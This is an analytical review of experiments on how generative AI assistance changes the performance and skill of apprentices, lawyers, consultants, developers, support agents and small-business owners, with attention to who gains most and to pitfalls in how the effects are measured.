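*Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI lets people do work they could not do before. The trial included 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. German apprentices follow a national curriculum, so the researchers could write tasks both within it and beyond it. After a common warm-up, each apprentice did one task from the curriculum and two beyond it that resembled the work of a software engineer or a network architect. Half had a paid ChatGPT account, and half had no internet access, as in their real examinations. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *New Technologies and Productivity* (2025), lists GPT-4o and GPT-5 as the models and allows 20 minutes per task.

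AI raised apprentices' scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, roughly doubling them. The gain was 26 to 31 points on the two tasks beyond the curriculum and largest on the curriculum task, which Brosch and colleagues interpret as a sign that AI helps most when people can combine it with knowledge they already have. Gains also tended to be larger on tasks where apprentices without AI scored lowest. This was partly because apprentices attempted work they would otherwise have skipped. In each of the two IT specialisms, the share who handed in any real answer rose most on the task that was hardest without AI. Apprentices also answered four questions about each task without AI, and those who had used AI on the tasks understood the material no worse, and on several tasks better.

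The pattern for hard tasks is a difference between tasks, so it does not show that weaker apprentices gained more than stronger ones. The two main comparisons between people in the registration were by AI literacy and by educational attainment and ability. Schooling before the apprenticeship made no systematic difference to the gain, unlike in Argentina. One possible reason is that all the apprentices had spent years in the same training, which would make earlier schooling a poorer guide to their skill at these tasks.

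Apprentices who rated their own AI literacy above the median generally gained more, and the difference was mainly in questions about using AI effectively rather than understanding how it works. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a trial with university students, likewise found that gains were related to skill at working with the AI, but not to grades or prior knowledge. An employer could ask staff the same questions before handing out licences, so AI literacy is a promising advance predictor. But people who rate themselves highly may also differ in other ways, such as confidence or general ability with computers, and staff may rate themselves less honestly once a licence depends on it.

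The consulting trial is a useful check because it assigned the prompting course at random. The course raised the quality of work on the shoe task slightly, from 1.31 points above the comparison group to 1.48. On the case designed for GPT-4 to get wrong, consultants who took the course did about 11 percentage points worse than those with GPT-4 alone, though the difference is only weakly significant. Training in prompting therefore helps people when the AI is right, but it doesn't teach them when to distrust it.

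### Marking scales with a ceiling

Because marking scales have a maximum score, strong workers can appear to gain little from AI. Suppose a weak worker would score 4 out of 10 alone, a strong one would score 8, and AI improves the work of both by 4 points. The weak worker's score rises to 8. The strong worker's answer deserves 12, but the grader can give it only 10. The gap between their scores shrinks from 4 points to 2, although the real gap is unchanged.

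In the Argentine trial, a ceiling on scores probably explains little of why the less educated gained more from AI. Only about 13% of the less educated people with AI and 21% of the more educated scored between 9.75 and 10. If these top scorers deserved more than the scale allowed, by the same amount in both groups, that amount would have to be about 5 standard deviations to explain why the less educated gained 0.41 standard deviations more. If only the more educated deserved more, it would have to be about 1.9, which is larger than the average gain from AI in either group. The researchers also had an independent colleague compare the answers in pairs and rank them with the Elo system used in chess, which has no top mark. The gap between the education groups narrowed on that measure too.

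One question was whether people found the root cause of the problem. Without AI, 49.5% of the less educated and 64.7% of the more educated found it. With AI, 84.1% and 88.1% did, gains of 35 and 23 percentage points. But AI reduced wrong answers by about two-thirds in both groups, 69% for the less educated and 66% for the more educated. The more educated gained fewer points because fewer of them had been wrong without AI. An employer who wants to prevent as many mistakes as possible would still prevent more by giving the tool to the less educated first, but the figures don't show that AI works any better for them.

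The same arithmetic affects the German result. An apprentice who would earn 60% of the points alone can't gain 44 percentage points, so tasks with low unaided scores have more room for large gains. This may partly explain why Brosch and colleagues found that gains tended to be larger on those tasks. Lenient grading also leaves less room for gains. In the consulting trial, human graders gave the group without AI an average of 4.4 out of 10, and their scores showed gains of 30% to 34%. When GPT-4 graded the same work, it gave that group an average of 7.1, and its scores showed gains of 17% to 19%.

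### Copied answers

Two people who submit the same answer get the same mark. Suppose an AI's answer is worth 7 out of 10, and a weak worker would score 4 alone and a strong one 6. If both paste in the AI's answer, the weak worker gains 3 points, the strong one gains 1, and the gap between them disappears, although neither has become better at the task. Baseline skill predicts the gain perfectly here, but only because the gain is the AI's score minus the person's own. If the AI's answer were worth 3, both would lose points, and the strong worker would lose more.

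Copying was common in these trials. In Argentina, 64% of assistant users' final answers included a full copy of AI text. Among the consultants, the prompting course increased copying from GPT-4, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that people who copied more scored higher. Copying could therefore account for much of the narrowing in both trials. It would also help explain why the debating trial had a different result, since a student in a live debate has to answer an opponent.

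An employer who needs a decent reply to an email benefits even if the worker copied it from the AI. But the employer might be able to get the same reply directly from the AI, so a trial should also grade the AI's unedited answer. Merali's trial did this, and the best models scored higher alone than people using them did. A copied answer is also a poor sign of a worker's future value, because it doesn't show what they can add. In the Argentine follow-up, people who got a lot of help and finished quickly did well on the task, but afterwards they could say little more about it than less educated people who had never had the assistant.

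### The limits of a set task

The researcher's choice of task can determine the result. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested their assignments on GPT-4 beforehand so that one set would suit it and the other would not. A trial with only the first set would have shown large gains, and a trial with only the second would have shown losses. Ordinary work mixes both kinds of task, and workers have to judge which is which. The tasks that suit AI also change as models improve, so a current model may easily handle a case that GPT-4 got wrong in 2023.

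Set tasks usually come with everything a person needs. The Argentine assistant already had the report, and the task required no knowledge of any particular firm. At work, people have to know which facts to give the AI and which colleague to ask for them, and experienced staff may be better at this. The researchers warn that the narrowing could shrink or reverse on tasks that depend more on dealing with other people.

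Researchers running a trial also decide who gets the tool and give those people a strong reason to use it. In the consulting trial, 97.6% of those with GPT-4 used it at least once. Use varies much more when it is optional. The journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* cites evidence that early users are disproportionately men and people who are confident with technology. If the people who would gain most are slow to start, a tool could widen gaps in performance in an office even if it narrowed them in a trial.

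Grading each answer separately misses how AI affects the answers as a group. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants with GPT-4 produced shoe ideas that were better on average but more alike. A firm that asks a hundred consultants for ideas wants variety, so the AI could be worth less to it than the average grade suggests.

Most of these trials lasted no more than a few hours, so they can't show what happens when people learn which jobs to hand to the AI, or when managers give the fastest workers more to do. They also don't measure effects on pay. A person whose reply to an imaginary boss improves by more than a standard deviation earns more only if a real employer notices and pays for the improvement.

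## Experiments that take the AI away again

The trials above graded work that people did with AI. An employer can't tell from a good grade on such work how much the person could do alone. Researchers can find out by letting people work with AI for a while, then taking it away and testing everyone without it. The questions after the Argentine task did this on a small scale, but they came straight after a task of about 20 minutes.

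A trial of this kind can measure two treatment effects. The performance gain is the one measured so far, in work done with AI at hand. The skill gain is the difference between what a person can do unaided after a period with AI and what they could have done unaided after the same period without it. The comparison group matters here because people also learn from ordinary practice. Here are two invented workers, scored out of 10:

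| | Weaker worker | Stronger worker |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, at the start | 4 | 6 |
| With AI, at the start | 7 | 7.5 |
| **Performance gain** | **3** | **1.5** |
| Alone, after three months with AI | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Alone, after three months without AI | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| **Skill gain** | **−1** | **1** |

The weaker worker's output rises twice as much as the stronger worker's, but she learns less than she would have without the tool. This could happen if the AI writes the passages she finds hard, since those are the ones she would have learned from. The stronger worker can compare the AI's version with his own idea and learn from the difference. But a chatbot that explains a hard passage may instead teach most to the person who understood it least.

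### The patent-lawyer trial

The clearest evidence from working professionals comes from *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026), which followed 133 American patent lawyers for three months. Patent lawyers write claims, the sentences that define what a patent protects, and usually take years to learn to write them well. The researchers invited 24 firms that do patent work for Google, and 11 took part. Within each firm, they randomly assigned about two-thirds of the lawyers, 90 in all, to use an AI writing tool. The other 43 kept using their usual legal software.

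Google Labs, the company's experimental products group, built the tool, InFlow. It could rewrite a passage on request, comment on a draft from the viewpoint of an editor or an expert, and look for inconsistencies. According to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the paper, Google updated InFlow several times between May 2025 and February 2026, including a switch of the main chat model to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lawyers who joined at different times therefore did not all use the same version.

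After about ten days, everyone drafted part of a patent from an inventor's notes and drawings, with AI if they had been assigned it. After about 90 days, they did a harder drafting task under the same rules. Then, with nobody allowed to use AI, they marked up, or "redlined", an AI-generated patent draft containing many errors. This tested whether they noticed, for example, that a word such as "essential" needlessly narrows what the patent covers. Two attorneys from an outside firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had been given AI.

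The table gives the effects of access in standard deviations. The last column is a rough 95% margin of error, calculated from the group sizes alone and assuming that scores vary as much in every group as in the comparison group.

| Task | Lawyers without the tool | Lawyers with the tool | Effect | Rough margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, day 10 | 35 | 70 | 0.34 | ±0.41 |
| Drafting, day 90 | 31 | 67 | 0.38 | ±0.43 |
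| Review without AI, everyone | 29 | 62 | 0.32 | ±0.44 |
| Review without AI, seniors | 22 | 45 | 0.45 | ±0.51 |
| Review without AI, juniors | 7 | 17 | no average gain | ±0.88 |

Adjusting for facts such as a lawyer's firm narrows the margins of error. If those facts explained half of the variation in scores, the margins would shrink by about 30%. None of the margins in the table would then include zero, though the one for everyone on the review task would come close.

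Seniors were lawyers with at least seven years' experience, a cut-off that Google's in-house lawyers recommended as standard in the profession. The gains in drafting came mostly from fewer weak drafts, with little increase in excellent ones. The gains looked larger for juniors than for seniors, but Dolan (2026), in *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them*, reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

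The overall gain of 0.32 on the review without AI comes from a newsletter, The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), and was entirely due to seniors. Juniors who had used the tool got more good scores and more poor ones than the other juniors, and far fewer middling ones. Autor and colleagues suggest that AI gave some juniors a springboard and others a cushion. The wider spread fits that idea, but the comparison group had only seven juniors, so one or two unusual reviews could create much of the pattern.

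Autor told *Fortune* that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*). He thinks only lawyers who already understood the work well could use the tool to improve their own skills. If he is right, less experienced workers gain more in performance with AI, while more experienced workers gain more in skill. A firm would then give licences to juniors first if it wanted better drafts this month, but to seniors first if it wanted better reviewers next year.

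However, the trial is too small to establish either half of that reading. The first half depends on the difference in drafting gains, which was not significant. For the second, seniors gained about 0.45 more than juniors on the review, but with these group sizes the margin is about ±1.0, or ±0.7 if adjustment removes half of the variation. Juniors may have gained nothing while seniors gained a lot, but the data are also consistent with juniors having gained more than seniors. The margins are also wide because the graders agreed only moderately. Park gives correlations of 0.47 to 0.59 between the two scores for the same work, compared with over 0.9 between the students and GPT-5-mini in Argentina.

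The trial was meant to be larger. The plan that Autor registered, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), allowed for up to 350 lawyers, and its entry for the smallest effect the trial could detect is blank. According to the plan, two-thirds would get the tool, partly because recruiting was difficult and partly to meet Google's goals for signing up users. An even split would have put about 12 of the 24 juniors in the comparison group for the review, which would have helped a little. Lawyers were also supposed to review drafts in both rounds but did so only in the second, so there is no earlier score against which to measure each lawyer's progress. Of the 133 lawyers, 42 did not finish. Dropout rates were similar with the tool (31%) and without it (33%), but the people who left may have differed between the groups.

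The review task may also have favoured lawyers who had learned to spot the typical errors of AI, because AI wrote the draft and some lawyers had used the tool for three months. Autor and colleagues chose reviewing because it resembles the judgement that seniors exercise in their ordinary work, so seniors may have had more practice to build on. A test on a draft by a human junior would show whether the seniors' gain extends beyond checking AI writing.

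According to Lichtenberg, Google ran the trial, paid its direct costs, supplied the tool and employs all six of Autor's co-authors, while Autor is a visiting fellow there. Google describes the paper as independent research that he did as part of the fellowship. The outside graders didn't know which lawyers had AI, which protects the scores from most of the bias that Google's involvement could cause. A company selling AI would also have little reason to invent the result for juniors. But Google's in-house lawyers helped to write the marking criteria, and the lawyers in the trial worked for firms that earn money from Google, so they may have tried harder with its tool than with another.

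### People learning something new

The patent lawyers already knew how to do their tasks, but in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested people on work outside their field. The researchers enrolled 986 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom said they had no coding experience, and 487 handed in work. Each tried two of three 90-minute data-science tasks, designed so that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, could not solve them alone. A random group had ChatGPT and 20 minutes of training in using it. The others had 20 minutes of training in Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources.

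Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on the coding task, 20 higher on statistics and 17 higher on prediction. Those who already had some coding skill did as well as professional data scientists on the coding and statistics tasks. Afterwards everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that those who had used it did better. They compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which adds strength only while a person is wearing it. The ChatGPT users also did no worse than people who had spent the same hours with Stack Overflow.

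After the tasks, consultants who had used ChatGPT were more overconfident about what it could do, and worse than the comparison group at guessing which problems it could solve. In Huang and colleagues' model, people who are bad at checking the AI's work are tempted to delegate without checking because they overrate the AI. A consultant could therefore finish such a project with the same technical knowledge as before but a greater risk of accepting a wrong answer on the next one.

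Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found that programmers learned less about a new library when they used AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave 52 software developers tasks that required a Python library they had not used before, and let a random half use an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, the assistant's users averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant did not make its users significantly faster at the tasks.

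Students in another trial learned more when they had access to AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use generative AI and had a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o open on their screens. The comparison group had a search engine, Wikipedia and the library's website. On a short test without AI right after the essay, students with access scored 0.25 standard deviations higher. The comparison group answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and students with access answered 6.3 percentage points more. Only 69% of students with access had used AI, so if access had no effect on those who didn't use it, the effect of use was about 0.36 standard deviations.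 A week later, on a longer test that everyone took without AI, the effect of access was 0.27 standard deviations.

Students in the middle of the performance distribution gained more than those at the top or bottom, so neither "weakest first" nor "strongest first" would identify in advance the students who benefit most. Splitting people into two halves, as the patent trial did, could also miss them, because each half includes some middling people. The first test had only five questions, so a ceiling on scores could explain the small gain at the top, but not the one at the bottom. Contractor and Reyes also report that AI access led to more rule-breaking during the test, so some of the immediate gain may come from students who looked things up. The gain a week later makes it less likely that cheating explains everything, but doesn't rule out cheating on that test.

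### Why results differ

How people use the tool is one likely reason. In the Middlebury trial, 44% of students with access asked AI to explain difficult ideas, and 16% had it draft answers. Students with access spent 10% less time drafting than those without it, and more time reading and searching. Among Anthropic's developers, those who asked the assistant conceptual questions tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But the developers chose how to use the tool, so this is only a correlation, like the patterns in the Argentine chat logs.

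Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development in Logical Reasoning*, measured ability before anyone had help. They gave 132 American graduates puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. Everyone worked alone for eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without a simulated AI, then alone again for eight. One version of the AI revealed the correct positions of three objects on request, and another revealed one. The AI was always right, and each request deducted a fraction of a point from the user's score.

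The more helpful version improved results while people had it. Once it was gone, it made no difference on average but widened the gap between stronger and weaker participants. Wu and colleagues split participants at the median by their speed and accuracy in the first eight minutes. In the last eight minutes, among those who had been given the helpful AI, the stronger half placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute and the weaker half 2.63, a substantially wider gap than among people without it. The stronger participants tried for themselves first and asked for help less often than the weaker ones, who asked early. Heavy users also did worse afterwards than people with similar starting scores who never asked, though Wu and colleagues matched these groups after the fact rather than assigning people to them at random.

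This result supports Autor's reading, since a measure taken before anyone had AI distinguished those who learned more from those who learned less. But puzzles in an hour-long online session are very different from patent law, and there is also evidence against his reading. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota describes a randomised trial with law students, who are beginners. Those who used AI early in a piece of legal analysis did better later in it, even after losing access.

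Expertise doesn't always protect people either. Scientific American describes Polish doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies before they began using an AI that flags precancerous growths. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. Once they were used to the AI, their results without it dropped significantly. Other things may have changed over those months, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it suggests that the type of help matters as well as the person's experience. The AI looked for growths on the doctors' behalf, whereas the senior lawyers still had to judge whether each suggested sentence was good.

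The unaided tests also differ. The developers and the Middlebury students answered questions about material they had just studied, while the patent lawyers, after three months of ordinary work, had to review an invention they had never seen. A person can remember facts about a software library or gene editing without becoming better at their job, and 90 minutes on a data-science task may be too little for anyone to learn much, with or without AI. Junior patent lawyers take years to learn the work, and a loss that builds up slowly could still be too small to measure after three months.

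## Experiments and staged rollouts in workplaces

In the trials above, researchers chose the tasks and graded the results. In ordinary work, people decide whether to use the tool, and colleagues rarely do the same tasks on the same day. Researchers can still measure the gain if the firm records each person's output, such as how many customer problems a support agent solves per hour.

### Gains by skill and experience in customer support

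*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large company that sells software to small American businesses. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. The company gave many of them an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents during the chat, and agents could edit or ignore its suggestions.

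This was a staged rollout, not a randomised trial. The company had a limited budget, two trainers taught everyone in small groups, and managers decided who went first. The share of agents with the tool in an average team rose from about 5% in October 2020 to about 70% by January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's results after getting the tool with the change over the same months among agents without it. The difference between the two changes is the tool's effect if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the tool. Random assignment would make that true on average, but in a staged rollout it is an assumption.

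The managers' choices made a large difference to the raw numbers. Agents who never got the tool solved 1.7 problems an hour. Those who got it solved 2.0 beforehand and 2.5 afterwards, so comparing 2.5 with 1.7 would credit the tool with 0.8. Adjusting for the month and the office reduces the gain to 0.47. Comparing agents with their own earlier results, and allowing for how people usually improve with time in the job, reduces it to 0.30, or 15%. (The 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave 14% on average and 34% for novices, figures that the later version replaces.)

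Managers might also have picked people who were about to improve. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each agent's own start date with the date the first person in their team got the tool. This gave a larger estimated gain of 0.55. A randomised pilot with about 50 agents gave similar results, but the researchers did not know who was in its comparison group, so they had to use all the other agents without the tool.

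The gains were very unequal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents on speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction, averaging the rankings over three months to reduce the effect of luck. With the tool, the lowest fifth solved 0.5 more problems an hour, a rise of 36%, while the highest fifth had no significant gain. The highest fifth's time per chat did not change, and their share of problems solved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly. Agents with less than a month in the job solved 0.7 more problems an hour, and those with over a year had no gain. Each comparison held the other characteristic constant, so skill and experience each predicted the gain.

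Some of the weakest agents would have recovered without help. To check for this regression to the mean, Brynjolfsson and colleagues plotted the output of weak, middling and strong agents before and after they got the tool. Output rose in all three groups, so the strong agents were not visibly falling back. However, agents usually improve with experience, which could hide a fall, and the plot doesn't show how much of a weak agent's improvement came from the tool. The result for time in the job is firmer, because luck can't change how long someone has worked there. Employers can also easily use time in the job to predict who will gain. New agents who had the tool from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

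### The best agents' practices

The company that built the assistant trained it on records of earlier chats and gave extra weight to those of the best agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool passed on the best agents' habits, such as asking more questions before offering a solution. That would explain why the best agents gained so little, since they already had those habits.

After the rollout, weaker agents' messages became more like those of stronger agents. Agents who followed the AI's suggestions most in their first month gained close to 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed them least. Agents chose how much to follow the suggestions, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

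The best evidence on whether agents learn from the assistant comes from software failures, which resemble the trials that take AI away. When the assistant stopped making suggestions, agents who had been using it still finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than before they first got it. The gain was larger among agents who had used the assistant longer, and it appeared only among those who had followed its suggestions closely. This suggests that they learned something that lasted. But failures were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and chats during a failure may have been different from usual.

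The assistant's effect also varied with how common the problem was. It shortened chats about the most common problems by about 10%, moderately rare ones by 14% and the rarest by 11%. Agents already knew how to handle the common problems, and the assistant's training data had few examples of the rarest. An employer could therefore predict gains from the problems people handle as well as from their experience. These results may depend on the tool's training, though, since a general chatbot that wasn't trained on the firm's best chats can't pass on what is in them.

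### Weak and strong agents at Alibaba

The trial by Ni and colleagues at Alibaba, described earlier, is a stricter test of who gains in customer support, because Alibaba chose at random which agents got the assistant. The work is also more routine. Chats last about eight minutes, agents usually handle two or three at once, and company rules fix which solutions they may offer. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% on average and total chat time by 1.1%. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

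Giving the assistant to the weakest agents first, as an employer might have done after reading the American study, would have worked at Alibaba for shortening chats but not for identifying problems. Chats became 5.7% shorter for the lowest-rated fifth of agents, compared with 1.1% on average, and did not become significantly shorter for the top two fifths. The lowest fifth's gain in identifying problems was 6.4%, slightly below average.

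Among the top fifth of agents, the assistant lowered customer ratings by an estimated 0.28 points and raised the share of customers who came back with the same problem by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents divided their attention. It sped up the opening of a chat, and the agent then turned to another customer while the first one waited. Among top agents, using it in every chat raised the time spent on other customers by an estimated 27% and made replies 9% slower. The delays were longest towards the end of the chat. Repeat contacts within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, but later ones did not rise significantly.

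Ni and colleagues also tested other explanations. The assistant's suggestions matched the agent's final description of the problem about as often for top agents as for weak ones. Top agents used the suggestions less and took no longer to decide on them. They also had no more chats open than top agents without the assistant. These checks make the explanation plausible, but the rise in time spent on other customers is only weakly significant.

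The fall in ratings is less convincing, because regression to the mean could produce it. The average agent got about 37 ratings in the four weeks that Ni and colleagues used to sort agents. Individual ratings vary so much that luck alone would typically move an agent's average by about 0.3 points. The top fifth therefore included many agents who had been lucky.

| Fifth by earlier ratings | Rating before | Rating with the assistant | Change | Estimated effect of access |
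|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Middle | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 3.64 | 3.67 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Highest | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

Like the bottom fifth's figures earlier, the estimates suggest that the analysis does not remove the effect of luck. They closely follow the raw changes, and the top fifth's estimate is larger than its raw change. The listed adjustments cover differences between agents and between days, but not how each fifth's ratings would have drifted without the assistant. Comparing top-fifth agents with and without the assistant over the same four weeks would solve the problem. The slower replies and repeat contacts are better evidence of a loss at the top because Ni and colleagues did not sort agents by them. However, agents who had a lucky month for ratings may also have had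 easy customers that month, which could have affected these measures too.

### Who takes up the tool

In the consulting trial, nearly everyone who was offered GPT-4 used it. At Alibaba, 18% of the agents with access never used the assistant and 6% used it in every chat. New agents, those with low ratings and those who usually had fewer chats open used it more. This difference in use changes the order of who gained most:

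| Fifth by earlier ratings | Share of chats with a suggestion used | Cut in identification time from access | Cut from use in every chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 39.3% | 6.4% | 15.5% |
| Second | 25.3% | 10.4% | 30.4% |
| Middle | 21.9% | 10.9% | 37.0% |
| Fourth | 18.0% | 7.1% | 31.5% |
| Highest | 18.3% | 3.9% | 16.7% |

Access to the tool helped the second fifth of agents more than the fourth, but using it helped the fourth slightly more. The last column is a better guide than the third for an employer who plans to build the suggestions into every chat, although relying on it means assuming that the agents who ignored the tool would gain as much as those who used it.

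Neither ranking is precise. For access, chance could explain all the differences between the lowest fifth and the others. For use, only the middle fifth clearly gained more than the lowest. When Ni and colleagues averaged results by hour instead of by day, the cuts from use were 33%, 40%, 40%, 23% and 15%, from the lowest fifth to the highest. The finding that the middle fifth gained most therefore depends on how the results are averaged, but the top fifth's gain was small either way.

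At the American company, agents followed 38% of suggestions on average, and the rate was about the same at every skill level, so unequal use can't explain why weak agents gained more there. Agents with over a year in the job followed 30% of suggestions at first and those with under three months followed 37%, but the groups were level after five months. A prediction based on who uses a tool in its first weeks could soon be out of date.

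Three trials with software developers also show how easily uptake changes. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer, with 4,867 developers. Each company gave a random group early access to GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 and 2023 completed code as people typed. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails five months later raised uptake to 42.5%. Soon afterwards, Microsoft ended the trial early because developers in the comparison group were asking for the tool. Many people who did not sign up at first may have overlooked the email, so low uptake was not a sign that they had little to gain.

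People's accounts of how they use an assistant can also be misleading. In a survey five months after the Alibaba trial, two-thirds of agents said they tended to follow the assistant's suggestions when they were busy. But in the trial's logs, agents used it slightly less when they had more chats open.

### Changing tasks

Cui and colleagues measured developers' output by counting pull requests, which are finished pieces of code submitted for colleagues to review. Using Copilot raised the weekly number by 26%, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. The margin is wide because developers submitted nothing in most weeks, including 63% of weeks at Microsoft and 87% at Accenture. The *Management Science* version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* also notes that results varied across the three trials. Two of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker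 of Copilot.

Less experienced developers took up Copilot more often and gained more from it, though Cui and colleagues call the evidence for the larger gains suggestive, and only Microsoft's data recorded seniority and tenure. Senior staff also write less code, so a tool that completes code could increase their pull requests less even if they used it just as skilfully. They may also spend the time saved on work that pull requests don't count, such as planning a project. And if juniors submit more code, seniors may have more to review. METR found that AI slowed experienced developers, but it measured the time taken on individual tasks rather than the number of pull requests.

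In the support studies, agents also changed how they worked when they had the tool. At the American company, each chat took 8.5% less time and agents had more chats open at once, so they handled about 15% more per hour. If Ni and colleagues are right, Alibaba's top agents switched between customers more, and their customers were worse off as a result. A trial with a single set task would miss both effects because participants have no other work to switch to.

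Firms also decide who gets which work. The American company gave each chat to whichever agent was free, but Alibaba's system takes past performance into account. Comparing top agents with and without the assistant is still fair, because both groups get their chats from the same system. Comparing the gains of top and bottom agents is harder, because their customers may differ in ways that broad problem categories don't capture.

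### People whom the firm has already hired

Like the consulting trial, the workplace studies include only people who got the job and stayed. At Alibaba, all the agents had worked in the role for less than a year, and for about four months on average, so the top fifth were the best beginners rather than veterans.

Experienced staff at Procter & Gamble, which makes household products, differed little in skill, so there was little difference for AI to reduce. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial, run from May to July 2024, in which 791 of the company's staff spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant that ran on GPT-4 (GPT-4o for the July sessions). Each pair had one person from research and development and one from a commercial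 department. Experts scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher.

For some participants, developing new products was a core part of the job, while others did it less often. These are the average scores of people who worked alone:

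| | Core part of the job | Not a core part |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| With AI | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Gain | 0.43 | 0.32 |

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, AI helped staff who were familiar with the work at least as much as it helped less familiar staff. With AI, less familiar staff did match pairs that included someone familiar with the work, as the paper emphasises. But familiar and less familiar staff were practically equal without AI, so there was no gap for it to close. Their gains differed by 0.11, with a margin of error of about ±0.42, so either group may have gained more. Familiarity was therefore a poor predictor of who would gain, although it might matter more among people with less experience than these participants. Those who worked alone had been at the company for about 12 years on average.

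Without AI, research staff suggested more technical ideas and commercial staff more market-focused ones. With AI, the two groups' ideas were about equally technical. This suggests that AI can supply some of what a colleague from the other department would have added. It doesn't show which department would benefit more from licences, because the comparison measures the kind of idea and not the gain in quality.

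AI assistance can change who stays in a job and who gets hired. At the American support company, fewer new agents left once they had the assistant. If some of those who stayed were struggling, the group with AI kept workers like those the comparison group lost, which could make the average gain look smaller than it was. Because new agents with the tool became productive much sooner, a firm might also hire people it would once have turned down. Its existing staff's gains would then poorly predict the new recruits' gains.

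## Experiments on firms

A support agent who solves more problems an hour is more productive, but her firm may not earn more as a result. To find out whether firms gain, researchers can randomly choose which firms get help with AI, then compare their revenue and profits with those of the other firms. In a Kenyan trial, an AI adviser made weaker firms do worse. In a later trial with startups, revenue nearly doubled when founders learned how other firms had reorganised around AI.

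### A business adviser on WhatsApp

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as poultry farms, fast-food joints and internet cafés, between May and November 2023. The median owner was 26 years old, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 at the 5th percentile to about $340 at the 95th.

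A random half of the owners could send questions over WhatsApp to an adviser built on GPT-4. The researchers instructed it to answer with three to five practical suggestions for a Kenyan business with little money, and owners could type a number to get more detail on any of them. The researchers warned owners that the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to follow. The other half received links to business training guides. Such guides rarely have any effect, and only one owner later mentioned them, so the experiment comes close to comparing the adviser with no help at all.

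Owners reported their weekly and monthly revenue and profits in three surveys before the trial and four in the two months after it began. The researchers combined these four measures into one index. On average, access to the adviser raised the index by 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.06 to 0.16, so there may have been a small gain, a small loss or no effect.

The average combined different effects on stronger and weaker firms. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, in the version published in *Management Science*, reports that the effect was over 0.20 standard deviations lower for initially weak firms than for strong ones. Weak firms did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while strong firms may have done over 15% better.

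The 10% loss may mean that weak firms' profits grew less with the adviser than without it, not that they fell. Average monthly profit across all the firms was about a third higher after the trial began than before. The 10% is also the effect of being offered the adviser, whether or not the owner used it. About 90% of the owners of weak firms asked it at least one question, so if the offer had no effect on the rest, using the adviser left weak firms' profits about 11% lower than they would otherwise have been.

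### Strong and weak firms

Otis and colleagues called a firm strong if its index was above the median in the surveys before the trial, and weak if it was below. They compared weak firms randomly assigned to have the adviser with weak firms randomly assigned to go without it, so regression to the mean does not distort the result.

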